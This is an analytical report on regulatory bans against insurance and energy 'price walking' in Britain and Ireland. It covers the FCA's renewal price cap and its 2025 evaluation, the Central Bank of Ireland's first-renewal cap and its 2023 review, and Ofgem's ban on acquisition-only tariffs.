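Clifford Chance's *Interim report shows risks of FCA becoming a pricing regulator* (2019) objected that the FCA had said how many policyholders paid more than the average but not how many paid less. This matters because moving everyone to the average would raise prices for those paying less. The FCA's figures allow a rough estimate. The median margin was above the mean in all four products, sometimes only slightly, which implies that fewer than half of customers were paying less than the average for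 their risk.

The FCA agreed with the industry that there was no evidence of excessive profits. Insurers made about £8 a year on the basic cover in a home policy and £2 in a motor policy, or £25 and £47 once add-ons, instalment charges and investment income were included. The FCA argued that inactive customers paid for other people's discounts and that constantly recruiting new customers wasted money, both of which can happen without high profits.

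Margins on combined buildings and contents cover were higher for customers with incomes below £30,000. This counts against another possible defence, that cheap introductory prices help people on low incomes to buy insurance, because margins on poorer customers should then have been lower. However, the FCA had data only on people who were already insured, so it could say little about those who might have gone without.

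The final report, published in September 2020, confirmed the main findings and added that even regular switchers did not always get a firm's lowest price. Alongside it, the FCA proposed capping each renewal at the equivalent new business price, which is the price the firm would quote that customer if they were new and came through the same sales channel. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* page records that the regulator later found an error in its computer code and raised its forecast of how much its remedies would save customers over ten years from £3.7 billion to £4.2 billion. The error did not affect the measurements of past margins.

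## The UK insurance ban and its measured effects

The FCA adopted the cap it had proposed in 2020, and firms have had to follow it since 1 January 2022. Under *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, part of the FCA's rulebook, firms may not quote a renewal price higher than the equivalent new business price on the day they prepare the renewal notice. The cap covers home and motor policies for consumers, along with add-ons, fees and credit for paying by instalments.

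The FCA had found price walking by measuring margins, but it wrote the rule about prices. This works because the firm compares each customer's renewal price with the price it would offer the same person as a new customer. Expected claims are the same in both cases, so if the prices match, the margins do too.

### Working out the equivalent new business price

The firm uses the customer's current details to work out what it would quote them as a new customer through the channel they first used. Each price comparison website counts as a separate channel. The firm must also deduct any new-customer cash incentive that it funds and the customer would qualify for.

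Suppose a driver first bought a policy through a comparison website. The insurer now quotes a new customer with the same details £300 on its own site and £280 through that comparison website, where it also pays £20 cashback. The renewal price can be at most £260. Vouchers, loyalty points and a free month of cover count as cash, but a toy or a chance to win back the premium does not, so firms can still offer new customers small extras.

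In some cases the comparison is harder to make.

| Situation | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| It no longer sells through the customer's original channel, or cannot identify it | Use the channel that its new customers use most |
| It has closed the product to new customers | Use the price of the most similar product that it or its group still sells, adjusted only for differences in cost |
| There is no similar product, or it would turn away a new customer with that risk | Set a price that does not discriminate by tenure |
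| It lacks information that it has for newcomers, such as how far ahead they asked for a quote | Choose its own method, without discriminating by tenure |
| It has learned more about the risk during the policy, for example from a device that records driving | Include the information, whether it raises or lowers the price |
| A broker moves the customer to another insurer | Treat the policy as a renewal for the broker and a new sale for the insurer |
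| The policy is a rolling subscription | Apply the cap to price increases and review the price at least once a year |

The cap is weakest for closed products with no similar replacement, because there is no new-customer price to compare with the renewal price. For these products, and whenever firms calculate the equivalent price, a broader rule bans them from systematically discriminating against customers because of their tenure. The FCA says that a pricing model should not generate systematically higher prices for longer-standing customers, whether or not tenure is one of its inputs. It also would not expect the difference between an insurer's risk price and the price it charges to grow with tenure, so its guidance keeps the margin test that exposed price walking.

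The FCA tried to block some obvious ways around the rule. A firm should not close a lower-priced sales channel to benefit from higher prices in another, or move existing customers to a new company or a superficially different product mainly to charge them more. It must keep records of how it confirms that it complies, such as pricing committee minutes and any analysis of whether similar customers get different prices.

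The cap stops firms from charging existing customers more than the equivalent new business price, but firms may charge them less, including by giving discounts to those who ring to haggle. The FCA tries to limit this by telling firms not to communicate with long-standing customers in ways that make them less likely to negotiate or shop around.

### Automatic renewal, attestation and pricing returns

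The FCA also made it easier to stop a policy from renewing automatically. Firms must tell customers at sale and at each renewal whether the policy will renew automatically, and must let them opt out through at least the same channels they could have used to buy it. Some firms had sold policies online but made customers phone to cancel renewal. The auto-renewal rules cover all general insurance except private health and pet policies. Separate rules from October 2021 required firms to check that older products, as well as new ones, offered fair value.

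To monitor the price cap, the FCA required a named senior manager at each firm to sign an attestation by 31 March each year. The manager had to confirm that the firm had complied with the pricing rules throughout the previous calendar year and that its pricing and sales practices did not discriminate against longer-standing customers. The original wording of this requirement appears in the FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025*. The attestation contained no prices, so its value lay in making one person answerable for the firm's compliance. Firms that could not sign had to explain why, and the FCA investigated them.

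Firms also had to send the FCA pricing returns, data forms showing how prices and other outcomes differed by tenure. The FCA followed up when a return suggested a breach. It also investigated when it received other intelligence, typically a run of customer complaints about higher renewal prices.

### Prices before and after the ban

In July 2025 Chan and colleagues published the FCA's evaluation of the whole package. They collected data from 16 home and 13 motor insurers and intermediaries, the same firms as in the market study except for one that had left the market. These firms had about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market. Each supplied records for roughly 10% of its customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024, about 7.8 million records for home and 11.7 million for motor in total.

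| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Extra paid by existing home customers | £95.38 | £49.17 | −£46.21 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |
| Extra paid by new motor customers | £20.76 | £109.19 | +£88.43 |

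In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices nearly halved because new customers paid more. Existing customers paid almost the same as before, but they still benefited, because insurers' costs were rising quickly and would otherwise probably have pushed their prices up. Actuarial Post's *FCA pricing rules makes winning new business more difficult* reported an estimate by the research firm GlobalData that price disparity in home insurance fell from 44.5% in 2021 to 9.2% in 2022. The FCA's averages imply a smaller fall over a longer period, from 54% of the new-customer price to 22%.

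New motor customers now pay £109 more than existing ones. Chan and colleagues count this wider gap as a success because new customers are riskier on average. Suppose the insurer expects claims of £400 from a new customer and £300 from an existing one. If both pay £450, its margin is 11% of the price for the new customer and 33% for the existing one. With a 20% margin on each, they would pay £500 and £375, a gap of £125.

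However, a wider gap does not prove that treatment became more equal. Firms could have raised new customers' prices by more than their risk justified, or the people who switched after 2022 could have been riskier than earlier switchers. General inflation explains little of the change, because average expected claims in motor insurance rose by 12%, which would have widened a £21 gap to only about £23.

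The better evidence is how margins changed with tenure. Before the ban, margins rose steadily the longer a customer stayed, in both markets. Afterwards they still rose with tenure, but much less steeply, as the rule should cause them to. This change appeared in motor and in all types of home insurance.

The margin data have weaknesses. To reduce the burden on firms, the FCA asked for expected claims only from 2021 onwards, and several firms changed how they calculated them during the period. The standard deviation of expected motor claims fell from £2,773 before the ban to £339 after it, so the earlier records probably include some unreliable extreme values. Pandemic lockdowns also reduced driving and claims in 2020 and early 2021. These problems make the exact size of the fall in margins uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the slope flattened across both markets.

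### How the FCA estimated the effect on average prices

The ban was meant to lower the average price across all customers and narrow the gap between what new and existing customers paid. In the first quarter of 2022, average prices fell by 5.9% for motor insurance and by between 6.6% and 12.0% for home insurance, depending on the type. Prices then rose sharply as parts, paint and labour became more expensive, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have confused the effect of the ban with that of inflation.

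Economists usually measure a rule's effect by comparing firms it affects with firms it does not. The ban covered every firm from the same day, so there was no unaffected group. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that firms had price-walked heavily with policies they had price-walked little or not at all. If the ban lowered prices, then the more firms had price-walked a policy, the more its price should have fallen relative to the others. This method is called continuous difference-in-differences because exposure to the ban varies by degree across groups of policies.

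The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) gives the details. The economists could not measure exposure policy by policy, because they did not know the equivalent new business price for each one. They sorted the records into about 15,000 groups with the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, on the assumption that firms priced each group in the same way. Many groups were too small to use, but those contained only around 1% of policies or fewer. Within each remaining group, they used data from 2021 to estimate

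margin = π × tenure + year + customer and product details + unexplained remainder.

Here π is the amount by which the margin rose with each extra year of tenure. A value of 0.03 means 3 percentage points a year. The economists set negative values to zero and assumed that each group had been price-walked to the same degree in 2019 and 2020. They then used all the years of data to estimate

price = policy group + month + β × π × after + unexplained remainder,

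where "after" is 1 for policies starting from January 2022 and 0 for earlier ones. The month term removes changes that affected all policies equally, such as general inflation, and the group term removes fixed differences between groups. What remains, β, shows how much further prices moved in the groups with more price walking.

For motor insurance, β was −247, so the average price for a group whose margins had risen by 10 percentage points a year fell by about £25 relative to a group with no price walking. The economists calculated the average effect per policy by multiplying β by the fall in average π after the ban. This gave a saving of £6.63, which implies that price walking had slowed by about 2.7 percentage points of margin a year.

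The FCA multiplied the estimated saving of £6.63 per policy by 27.9 million motor policies to get £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years with later savings discounted at 3.5% a year. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error, runs from £0.68 to £12.59 per policy, or from £163 million to £3.0 billion over ten years. The calculation assumes that firms outside the sample behaved like those in it and that the saving lasts all ten years.

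### How solid the motor saving is

The main report gives one version of the motor estimate. The annex gives four others, which handle extreme prices or other factors differently.

| Version of the calculation | β for all motor policies | Standard error | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, without the highest and lowest 2.5% of prices | −247 | 113 | Yes |
| Without the highest and lowest 0.25% | −210 | 163 | No |
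| With all prices | −167 | 197 | No |
| With extra controls, such as age, area and vehicle | −157 | 159 | No |
| With a simpler measure of past price walking | −233 | 124 | No |

All five versions of the estimate show lower prices, but only the main one is statistically significant at the usual level. Although there are good reasons to drop implausibly high or low prices, the main version left out more than 500,000 of 11.1 million records, and the result loses significance when most of them are put back. The FCA also acknowledges that its standard errors may be too small, because it treated π as known when calculating them, though π is an estimate. If the main estimate's standard error were 12% larger, its confidence interval would include zero.

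The method also assumes that the ban had no effect on policies that had little price walking before it. The FCA says it cannot be fully confident of this. A firm that had to cut prices for one group might have raised them for another to protect its profits. If prices fell by £5 in a heavily price-walked group and rose by £5 in an equally large group with no price walking, the method would find a relative fall of £10, although the average customer had saved nothing. Any such price rise would make the estimated saving too large.

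The estimate could also be too small. Many firms told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022 to be ready in time, so some of the ban's effect would fall in the "before" period. Prices in heavily and lightly price-walked groups had followed similar trends before the ban, which supports the comparison. But groups with above-average price walking made 42% of their sales through comparison websites, compared with 5% for the rest. If prices on those websites would have moved differently after 2022 even without the ban, the estimate could wrongly include that difference.

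The separate results for new and renewing motor customers are also puzzling. The model by Coen and colleagues suggests that new-customer prices should have risen most in the groups with the most price walking. In the annex, new-customer prices in those groups instead fell relative to the others, and by more than renewal prices did. Price rises in the less affected groups or different trends between sales channels could explain this. Overall, a small saving for the average motor customer is plausible, but the £1.6 billion figure is very uncertain.

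For home insurance, the FCA found no statistically significant effect on average prices and did not put a monetary value on the effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that competition may have been too weak for the ban to lower prices much, because the ten largest firms had about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% in motor. Alternatively, the effect may have been too small for their method to detect. Existing customers may still have gained, since their prices can fall while new customers' prices rise, leaving the average unchanged.

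The FCA had forecast that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years, with £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £1.7 billion in home insurance. The central estimate of motor savings is a little under two thirds of the £2.5 billion forecast, though the top of the range exceeds it. The expected home insurance savings have not appeared in the data.

### Switching, cover and compliance costs

The FCA had also forecast benefits of £1.0 billion to £1.13 billion over ten years from less wasteful switching and easier cancellation. Chan and colleagues could not measure the time customers spent switching or cancelling, so they looked at the share of policies that customers did not renew with the same firm. Between 2020 and 2022, this share fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor. It rose among newer customers and fell among long-standing ones, as the FCA had expected.

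The evidence is too weak to support Chan and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits should be close to the forecast. The overall rates barely moved, and some people who did not renew may have given up insurance altogether. The share of policies set to renew automatically also increased, from 54% to 70% in home and from 74% to 77% in motor. The share of customers who opted out rose only modestly, from 15% to 17% in home and from 11% to 15% in motor.

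Lower prices would be worth less if firms had also cut cover. Average claims payouts were stable up to 2023, and home policies for longer-standing customers had higher cover limits. In motor insurance, the compulsory excess, the part of a claim the customer must pay, rose. The FCA found no sign that firms had stripped common features out of their policies. However, the comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the ban. A quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample did not sell such policies. Chan and colleagues reached no overall conclusion on quality.

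Compliance costs also differed from the forecast. In these figures, large firms are those with more than £500 million a year in home and motor premiums.

| Average cost per firm | Forecast | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, one-off | £2.2m | £5.0m |
| Large firms, one-off | £9.4m | £6.3m |
| Small firms, each year | £0.3m | £0.8m |
| Large firms, each year | £0.7m | £1.2m |

Only six small firms and five large ones answered the voluntary question. Firms with high costs had more reason to reply, so the figures may overstate what a typical firm spent. Changes to pricing were the biggest one-off expense for both groups.

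### Why margins still rise with tenure

After the ban, average margins were still somewhat higher for long-standing customers. In some groups of policies, this pattern remained even after the economists controlled for characteristics such as age and location. The FCA's supervisors looked into firms with this pattern and generally accepted that pricing errors or differences in the mix of customers had caused it.

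The mix changes because customers who choose a policy mainly on price are more likely than others to leave for a cheaper one. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies at a 10% margin to price-focused customers, half of whom renew each year. It sells another 100 at a 30% margin to customers who care less about price, and 90% of them renew.

| Years since joining | Bargain hunters left | Others left | Average margin |
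|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 23% |
| 3 | 13 | 73 | 27% |
| 5 | 3 | 59 | 29% |

The average margin rises by 9 points in five years, even though each customer who stays pays the same margin throughout. This complies with the rule if the firm would quote new customers the same way. A firm can therefore still charge more to people it expects to be less sensitive to price, as long as it does so from the start and the policy offers fair value. Those customers are better off than under price walking in one respect, because the higher margin is included in their first quote, when they are most likely to be comparing offers.

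In its market study, the FCA checked for this effect by following the same customers through several renewals. The evaluation data included up to three renewals after the ban for some customers, but Chan and colleagues published no such test. They based their conclusion that most of the remaining slope is harmless largely on what firms told supervisors and how supervisors judged it.

A pricing error breaks the rule if it pushes a renewal price above the equivalent new business price. This can happen when a system fails to use a customer's updated details to calculate the price. The FCA describes such errors as common but not unreasonably frequent. It also found a few cases in which firms had misunderstood the rules, but no evidence of deliberate avoidance. Firms compensated the affected customers, and the evaluation mentions no fines.

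Outsiders can do little to check this account. The FCA asked firms to mark every policy on which they had identified a breach and to state the overcharge and the compensation. The evaluation omits the totals for all three, the firms' names and the number of firms the FCA investigated, so "common" could mean thousands of policies or hundreds of thousands. A customer can compare a renewal price with a new quote through the same channel, but the two may legitimately differ if the insurer has changed its prices since preparing the renewal notice or knows more about an existing customer's risk.

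Chan and colleagues also describe two strategies that could roughly preserve the old pricing without breaking the cap on any single product. In brand cycling, a firm with several brands prices one cheaply to attract customers, then raises that brand's price for new and existing customers alike. New customers stop coming, but many existing ones stay, and the firm recruits through another brand. In tiered pricing, a firm launches a cheaper "bronze" version for newcomers and relabels the existing policy "silver" or "gold", so it can compete for new business without cutting prices for existing customers.

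Either strategy could bring back a loyalty penalty that would not show up in a comparison within one brand or product. But firms have ordinary reasons to run several brands or to sell basic cover when household budgets are tight. The FCA says it must judge each case on its facts and will keep watching.

### Less reporting since 2025

The FCA has since cut back the reporting it set up to monitor the ban. It abolished the yearly attestation from 1 August 2025. According to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*, the regulator said there were "more proportionate ways of ensuring senior managers remain accountable". The legal instrument that abolished the attestation also removed a requirement for intermediaries to tell the FCA when they gave up commission or paid cash incentives on more than a quarter of their home or motor policies.

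On 1 April 2026 the FCA dropped three of the six pricing forms. *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) lists them as a financial-year return on core products and two returns on products closed to new customers. *Handbook Notice No 139* (2026) gives the reason as "the data is no longer needed". Insurers must still file the main pricing form, and intermediaries that set prices have their own version. The FCA's page *Simplifying the insurance rules* records further changes to pricing reports that summer.

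There is a reasonable case for dropping the attestation, which took firms effort and gave the FCA little information that it could not get from price data or by asking for records. Dropping the closed-product forms is harder to defend. The main returns also contained the information in them, but problems with these products may be harder to spot without a separate form. Closed products are also the ones that may have no new-customer price to use as a cap, and some insurers used to raise prices on them by the same amount every year.

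## Ireland's ban, which keeps the new-customer discount

Ireland's ban on price walking in motor and home insurance took effect on 1 July 2022, six months after Britain's. It caps prices from the second renewal onwards but lets insurers charge new customers less. The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates the country's insurers, provided the evidence for the ban in its *Review of Differential Pricing in the Private Car and Home Insurance Markets* (2021).

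The review covered 11 insurers and intermediaries, which accounted for more than 90% of Ireland's private car and home policies. In the first of three phases, Central Bank staff read more than 2,000 documents on pricing and carried out 44 inspections. In the second, they analysed policy records and surveyed customers, and in the third they drew up proposals.

### What firms said about their own pricing

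In the first phase of its review, the Central Bank found that a number of firms had failed to recognise or acknowledge their use of differential pricing, its term for charging customers different prices for reasons other than risk and cost of service. Yet most of the providers used it in some form, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank Publishes Interim Report of Differential Pricing Review* (2020). In many cases inspectors saw no sign that the board had properly considered how the firm's pricing affected customers.

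In September 2020 the Central Bank sent chief executives its definition. Any firm that thought its pricing fell outside the definition had to write down why and get its board to agree. After that, every firm worked out how its practices fitted the definition.

A regulator that only asked firms whether they practised differential pricing would have undercounted the firms that did. The policy records came from the same firms but were better evidence, because insurers had estimated each customer's cost to set prices, not to answer a regulator's question.

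### Comparing price with expected cost

The FCA had worked from samples, but the Central Bank collected data on every car and home policy that the 11 firms wrote from 2017 to 2019, almost 11 million records. It divided the price of each policy by the insurer's estimate of what the policy would cost the insurer. At a ratio of 1.25, a customer with an expected cost of €700 pays €875, and the insurer's expected margin is 20% of the price.

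The FCA had deducted only expected claims. The Irish estimate also included expenses, commission, levies and reinsurance, which differ between customers, so it came closer to the full cost of serving each one. The Central Bank checked that the estimates contained all these parts in reasonable proportions, but it did not examine the models that produced them. For most policies sold through intermediaries, it knew only what the insurer had received, so it would have missed any margin the intermediary added.

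At their first renewal, car customers paid on average 1.09 times their expected cost. Those who had stayed for nine years or more paid 1.25 times. In home insurance, the ratio rose from 1.02 to 1.35. The Central Bank put this in euros:

| | Expected cost | Price at first renewal | Price after nine years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | €700 | €763 | €875 | €112 |
| Home | €350 | €357 | €473 | €116 |

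In home insurance, prices rose with tenure while expected costs stayed roughly level. In car insurance, average prices were roughly flat from the fourth year, but expected costs kept falling because long-standing customers were safer drivers. Customers told the Central Bank's researchers that they felt fairly treated when the renewal price matched the previous year's, so a driver whose bill stayed the same while their risk fell would have had no reason to suspect price walking.

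Some car insurers also used tenure to estimate risk, because they had found that long-standing customers claimed less than otherwise identical newer ones. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model imposes a loyalty penalty just because it uses tenure as an input. Tenure may lower the expected cost in one part of the calculation and raise the margin in another.

To separate tenure from other differences, the Central Bank ran regressions on about 3 million policies from 2019:

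log(price / expected cost) = tenure + customer and policy details + insurer + region + unexplained remainder

The details included age, type of cover, past claims and features of the car or home. Because the ratio is expressed as a logarithm, the results can be read as percentage differences in the ratio. Each figure below compares customers with similar customers who were at their first renewal.

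| | New customers | After three years | After nine years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bought directly | −10% | +8% | +19% |
| Car, through an intermediary | −7% | +3% | +15% |
| Home, bought directly | −15% | +9% | +19% |
| Home, through an intermediary | −16% | +13% | +34% |

These regressions compare different customers in a single year, so they cannot show that any one person's margin rose. Policies with higher ratios were also more likely to renew, up to a ratio of about 1.5, which could have created part of the pattern. But firms later complied with the ban by no longer using tenure to raise prices, which implies they had been doing so.

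Automatic renewal had little effect on prices. Direct customers who renewed without negotiating paid 1% to 2% less relative to cost than other renewing customers, whereas the FCA had found higher margins on automatically renewed home policies.

### Who paid more

The consumer research began with 12 focus groups and 12 in-depth interviews, which helped researchers word a telephone survey of 5,466 policyholders. The Central Bank drew the survey sample from firms' records, so it could link people's answers to what they paid.

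Among customers who renewed, 51% of home insurance customers and 37% of car insurance customers said they stayed because they thought they already had a good deal. Of the car insurance customers who renewed automatically, 32% believed their premium would fall if they stayed, compared with 23% of other car insurance customers.

In home insurance, people with household incomes of €110,000 or more were about 9 percentage points more likely than those below €40,000 to be in the quarter of customers with the highest price-to-cost ratios. In Britain, by contrast, the FCA had found higher margins on lower-income customers with combined buildings and contents cover. The Central Bank found no link between the ratios and education or financial sophistication. Older people paid more relative to cost, mainly because they had stayed with their insurer longer.

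The survey probably missed some of the least engaged customers. Interviewers spoke to about 45,000 people, and only 12% completed the interview, which took 29 minutes on average. Home customers in the sample had an average tenure of 2.9 years, compared with 3.6 years in the full records.

### The cap starts at the second renewal

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013 (Section 48(1)) (Insurance Requirements) Regulations* (2022) cap prices from the second renewal onwards. A firm may not charge more than the equivalent first renewal price, which is what it would charge the same customer if they were renewing for the first time.

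Suppose a policy costs €420 a year to provide, and neither the risk nor general costs change. An insurer that practises price walking might charge €360, €420, €460 and €500 over four years. The table shows how it could respond to each country's rule, including ways to collect the same total from a customer who stays.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price walking | €360 | €420 | €460 | €500 | €1,740 |
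| Irish rule, first-renewal price unchanged | €360 | €420 | €420 | €420 | €1,620 |
| Irish rule, same total | €360 | €460 | €460 | €460 | €1,740 |
| UK rule, same total | €435 | €435 | €435 | €435 | €1,740 |

The UK rule would forbid both Irish price paths, because in each the second-year price is higher than the €360 the insurer quotes new customers.

If every insurer priced this way, someone who switched each year would pay €1,440 over four years under the Irish rule and €1,740 under the UK rule. In the Irish case with the same total, a customer who doesn't switch still pays a loyalty penalty of €100 a year. The Central Bank counts only increases after the first renewal, so it would say the penalty had gone.

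Prices can still rise from year to year. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Regulations 2022* (2022), a set of questions and answers for firms, explains that a change in risk, expected claims or the insurer's general rates can raise the equivalent first renewal price, which also raises the cap.

That price is hypothetical for anyone past their first renewal, so a firm might be tempted to set it too high. The regulations therefore bar firms from setting it systematically above what they actually charge customers at their first renewal. The rules for closed products are much like the UK's.

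| | Ireland | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at first renewal | None | Equivalent new business price |
| Cap at later renewals | Equivalent first renewal price | Equivalent new business price |
| Sales channel used for the comparison | The one used for the latest renewal | The one the customer first bought through |
| Yearly check | Internal review with a written record | Signed attestation, until 2025 |
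| Regular pricing returns | None under the 2022 regulations | Required, but fewer since 2026 |

### Why the discount survived

The Central Bank wanted people who shop around to keep their discounts. It considered relying on clearer information alone, but concluded that this might not protect customers from increasingly advanced pricing methods.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Feedback Statement* (2022) summarises 14 responses to its proposals. Some respondents argued that banning new-customer discounts as well as price walking would make it harder for new insurers to win business, push existing ones to merge and hurt vulnerable people who rely on shopping around. One respondent asked whether a ban on price walking went far enough. Respondents also warned of a price shock at the first renewal, when the whole discount could disappear at once. The Central Bank kept its plan but gave no figures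 on the effects of a wider ban.

A single jump at the first renewal is easier to notice than a series of small increases. Since 2019, Irish car insurers have had to print last year's premium beside the renewal price. But new customers may not expect the jump. The final regulations left out the Central Bank's proposal that firms tell them when their price includes a new-business discount, as the law firm A&L Goodbody notes in *Price walking regulations published*.

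### The yearly review

Within two months of each year end, firms must review their motor and home pricing to assess whether they discriminate by tenure, whether the equivalent first renewal price is systematically too high for longer-standing customers, and whether their controls stop pricing models from raising prices as tenure grows. They must fix any problems and keep a written record. Before making any important decision about how they comply, they must also record why the decision is consistent with the rules.

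Firms send these reviews to the Central Bank only if it asks for them. The Bank let each firm choose its own method but warned against a "tick box" approach. This relies heavily on self-assessment in a market where some firms had failed to recognise what they were doing. However, inspectors can test the written record, including the reasons a firm gave before it changed its pricing.

The Central Bank found that the first reviews varied in detail and sophistication. Some firms had checked every pricing practice against each regulation and looked for the causes of price differences by tenure. Others had not shown that they had considered each regulation, and the Central Bank told them to improve.

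### What the 2023 assessment found

A 2022 law required the Central Bank of Ireland to report on the ban to the finance minister. The resulting *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations in the Private Car and Home Insurance* (2023), published that December, used data from the firms in the original review, covering policies from October to December 2022.

The first test divided each renewal price by the equivalent first renewal price, which is the cap. The average was below 1 at every tenure, between 0.95 and 0.99 in home insurance and between 0.94 and 0.98 in car insurance. The Central Bank concluded that all the firms were complying and said results for individual firms followed the same pattern. However, an average below 1 can hide breaches. If nine customers pay 0.94 times the cap and a tenth is overcharged at 1.14 times, the average is still 0.96. The test also relied on caps that the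 firms calculated themselves.

The second test repeated the comparison of price with expected cost.

| Price divided by expected cost | New | First renewal | Second renewal | Ninth renewal or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2017–2019 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| Home, late 2022 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Car, 2017–2019 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Car, late 2022 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

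The price gap between customers at their first renewal and those at their ninth or later fell from 33% of expected cost to 9% in home insurance, and from 16% to 1% in car insurance. This is strong evidence that firms changed how they priced by tenure. The price gap between new customers and those at their first renewal also shrank slightly in both markets, so the feared price shock did not appear in the averages.

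After the ban, new customers still paid less relative to expected cost than the longest-standing customers. The gap was 18% of expected cost in home insurance and 9% in car insurance, or about €63 a year on a home policy that costs €350 to provide or a car policy that costs €700. Before the ban, it would have been about €161 on the home policy and €189 on the car policy.

From the second renewal onwards, where the cap applies, the ratio for home insurance still climbed from 0.94 to 1.08. The Central Bank discussed the remaining slopes with firms and accepted that they came from differences in business mix, sales channels and risk modelling. These explanations are plausible, but the report gives only averages, without the controls used in the 2021 regressions, so outsiders have to trust the supervisors' judgement, as in Britain.

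It was too early to tell whether the change would last, because a customer with an annual policy could have renewed only once under the new rules by the end of 2022. The assessment did not estimate whether the ban had raised or lowered the average price across all customers. The share of customers who switched rose from 18.3% in the first half of 2022 to 21.1% in the second, but the Central Bank cautioned that the sample size and the time of year might explain the difference.

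### European guidance and the 2026 rules

In March 2023 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued a statement on differential pricing. According to the Central Bank, insurers may keep offering discounts to attract customers, but repeatedly raising a customer's price because they are unlikely to shop around breaks EU rules on selling insurance. The statement therefore covers more than price increases based on how long a customer has stayed.

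On 24 March 2026 Ireland incorporated the 2022 regulations into a wider set of consumer protection rules, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Consumer Protection Regulations and Standards for Business to Apply from Today* (2026). The firm's earlier briefing, *CPC and Standards for Business* (2025), described the changes to the insurance rules as less substantial than those to the main consumer code. The definition of a consumer now includes small businesses with a turnover below €5 million, according to William Fry's *The Consumer Protection Code comes into force* (2026). The limit in the 2022 rules was €3 million.

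## Energy: the British ban on tariffs for new customers only

British energy suppliers offer households a fairly short list of gas and electricity tariffs, which they must publish. Each tariff sets a price per unit and a daily standing charge. Neighbours on the same tariff, with the same kind of meter and payment method, pay the same rates no matter when they joined. A regulator can therefore often find a loyalty penalty by comparing two prices on a supplier's list, without the cost estimates that the FCA and the Central Bank of Ireland had to collect from insurers.

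Suppose a supplier charges new customers £1,600 a year for a one-year fixed deal and existing customers £1,700 for the same deal on the same day. Both groups use the same amount of energy, and the supplier spends more to recruit new customers than to keep existing ones, so the loyalty penalty is at least £100.

Comparing fixed tariffs with variable ones takes more care. Suppliers buy energy for customers on variable tariffs months ahead, but they can price a new fixed deal at the latest wholesale price. After wholesale prices fall, the fixed deal may be cheaper even if the margin on both is the same. In 2025 customers on fixed tariffs paid about £115 less on average than those on capped tariffs, according to Credit Connect's *Energy price cap to fall by 7% from April*. Some of that gap may reflect when suppliers bought the energy, so the £115 does not measure the loyalty penalty.

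### The price cap on default tariffs

When a fixed deal ends, a customer who does not choose another moves to the supplier's default tariff, usually a variable one. Before the price cap, most of the loyalty penalty in energy came from these default tariffs. In a survey for the CMA's energy market investigation (*Appendix 8.1 Customer survey*), 89% of respondents knew they could switch supplier, but only 44% had ever done so and 13% had done so in the past year, so telling people they could switch was unlikely to solve the problem.

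Parliament legislated for a price cap in 2018, and since January 2019 Ofgem has limited what suppliers can charge on default tariffs. It sets the cap at the level an efficient supplier would need to cover its costs and make a small profit, and now updates it every three months. The FCA could not have set one price for home insurance in this way, because expected claims vary much more between customers than the cost of supplying a unit of energy does.

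*Fuelling Fairness* (2024), a consultancy's report on the cap, found that the poorest tenth of households saved six to seven times as much as the richest tenth, as a share of disposable income. They did not necessarily save more pounds, because a £100 saving is six times as large a share for a household with one-sixth of the income. The report also found that the indirect costs of the older, larger suppliers fell by 17.8% in real terms between 2019 and 2021, which it attributed to the cap's tight allowance for operating costs.

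The cap does not cover fixed deals, so a supplier could still offer new customers better ones than it offered existing customers.

### A crisis measure written into suppliers' licences

Ofgem banned acquisition-only tariffs, which are open only to customers joining from another supplier. Its main aim was to prevent more suppliers from failing. Wholesale prices had risen steeply since autumn 2021, and suppliers were buying energy in advance at those high prices. If prices then fell sharply, a rival could buy at the lower price, undercut a supplier that had bought earlier and take its customers. That supplier would then have to sell its surplus energy at a loss.

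Ofgem introduced two temporary rules against this on 14 April 2022. The Market Stabilisation Charge required a supplier that gained a customer to compensate the previous supplier for part of its loss. The second rule, the ban on tariffs for new customers only, made deep discounts more expensive because existing customers could claim them too. Consumer protection was a secondary aim from the start. Ofgem's *Market-wide derogation from SLC 22B for Fixed Retention Tariffs* (2022) explains that the ban was also meant to limit price discrimination against loyal customers and help people who were less able to switch.

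Suppose a supplier cuts £100 from a deal to attract 10,000 new customers. If the deal is open only to new customers, the discount costs £1 million. Under the ban, existing customers can take the deal too, and if 90,000 do, the discount costs £10 million. For a new supplier with 1,000 existing customers, the same discount would cost at most £1.1 million. The ban therefore restrains large suppliers much more than new ones.

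The wording is short. Under condition 22B, as it appears in Ofgem's *Modification of the standard conditions of all electricity supply licences* (2023), suppliers must make all their tariffs available to both new and existing household customers. There are four exceptions:

- fixed deals that are no longer on sale;
- old open-ended tariffs that are no longer on sale, if they comply with a separate licence condition;
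- collective switching deals, in which an outside organiser invites suppliers to compete for a large group of customers;
- tariffs for a particular group, as long as the criteria do not relate in any way to whether someone is a new or existing customer.

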